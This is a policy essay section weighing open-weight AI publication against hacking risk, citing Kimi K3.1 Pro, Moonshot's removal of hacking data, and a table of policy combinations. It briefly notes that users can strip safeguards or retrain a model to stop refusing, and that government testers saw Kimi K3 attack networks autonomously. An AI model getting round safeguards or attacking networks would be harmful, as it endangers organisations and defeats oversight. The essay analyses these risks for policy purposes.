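### Openness with safeguards

Supporters of openness argue that published weights help defenders too. A hospital can run an open-weight model without sending patient records to anyone, and researchers can study how it fails. Ball judged in April 2025 that benefits such as competition, open science and the spread of the technology probably outweighed the added risks of open frontier models. But Ball warned that users can remove the safeguards, and that the balance could change with later models.

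Lambert argued against alarm in April 2026, the week Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. People had predicted disaster from open models after GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, and both times the fear passed. Lambert guessed that a model like Mythos Preview might have 8 trillion parameters and need about 100 H100s to run, at around $10,000 a day. Far fewer people could afford that than could download the model. Open models also usually arrived 6 to 18 months after closed ones, which Lambert considered a good balance between safety and openness.

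Events have weakened the arguments about cost and delay. The 47 gaming cards that can hold Kimi K3.1 Pro would cost about as much as 12 days of the rental Lambert imagined. The model also caught up with Mythos 5 in less time than the shortest delay in Lambert's range.

Lambert's argument against a general ban has held up better. If one country stopped publishing models, developers elsewhere would continue and that country would lose its influence over them. The leading open-weight models already come from China, so an American ban would not have kept Kimi K3.1 Pro off the internet. Lambert accepted that hacking might be a reason not to publish some models, and asked for research on that specific danger before any general restriction.

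Moonshot tried to reduce the danger while still publishing its model. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported in October that the company had cut Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability before release. By Constantin's figures, removing training data lowered the model's score from 90.5% to 81%, which doubled its failure rate. But Kimi K3 had scored 33%, so the removal took away only about a sixth of the newer model's improvement.

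British and American government testers had already found that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone gave it a way in (TechInformed, *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*).

Lambert guesses that the removal had so little effect because a model can learn most of what it needs for hacking by becoming extremely good at programming, which it can practise on public code. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* advertises major advances in coding. A developer that wanted to remove hacking ability completely might have to make the model worse at programming, and few customers would want that.

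Removing training data, as the Arc Institute did with Evo 2, may work better in biology, which depends more on obscure facts. Someone could still add the missing data through further training, or let the model search scientific papers. That takes more effort and expertise than training a model to stop refusing, so the precaution should deter some novices, though it is unlikely to stop a well-funded laboratory.

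### Combining the policies

A government doesn't have to choose only one of the four, but some combinations work better than others.

| Combination | How the policies can work together | Where they conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Defence first and tighter control | Controls give defenders more time | Very low thresholds also restrict defenders |
| Defence first and restraint | Defenders keep using existing models | A halt rules out stronger models for defence |
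| Defence first and openness | Developers publish after defenders have had early access | Publication ends the head start even if repairs are unfinished |
| Tighter control and restraint | Both require governments to know where chips are | A halt needs stricter limits and foreign inspections |
| Tighter control and openness | Controls limit how many copies an attacker can run | Users of published weights don't need the chips for training |
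| Restraint and openness | Developers publish models that are clearly safe | Nobody can recall a model that turns out to be dangerous |

Tracking large stocks of chips is useful under most of these policies, and a government can do it now without deciding whether it will ever want a halt. Barnett's advice to steer small buyers towards cloud companies is more divisive, because it would take private hardware away from some of the defenders that open-weight models help most.

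Developers could put defence first and still publish their models' weights if they waited long enough before publishing. Moonshot and Z.ai published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 only about two weeks after announcing the models, and software makers usually need far longer than that to fix a flaw and get the repair to users. A delay of four to six months would be more realistic, but the United States can't impose one on Chinese developers, and a developer that waited alone would lose customers to one that didn't.

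The deepest conflict is between defence first and restraint, over whether to train the next model. A supporter of defence first would train it, keep the weights private and give defenders several months to use it. A supporter of restraint would expect the weights to leak or a competitor to match the model, and would worry that a sufficiently capable model could be dangerous even inside the company that trained it. The disagreement depends on how dangerous the next model will be, so giving defenders more compute doesn't settle it. Barnett thinks nobody can reliably predict that danger before training the model.
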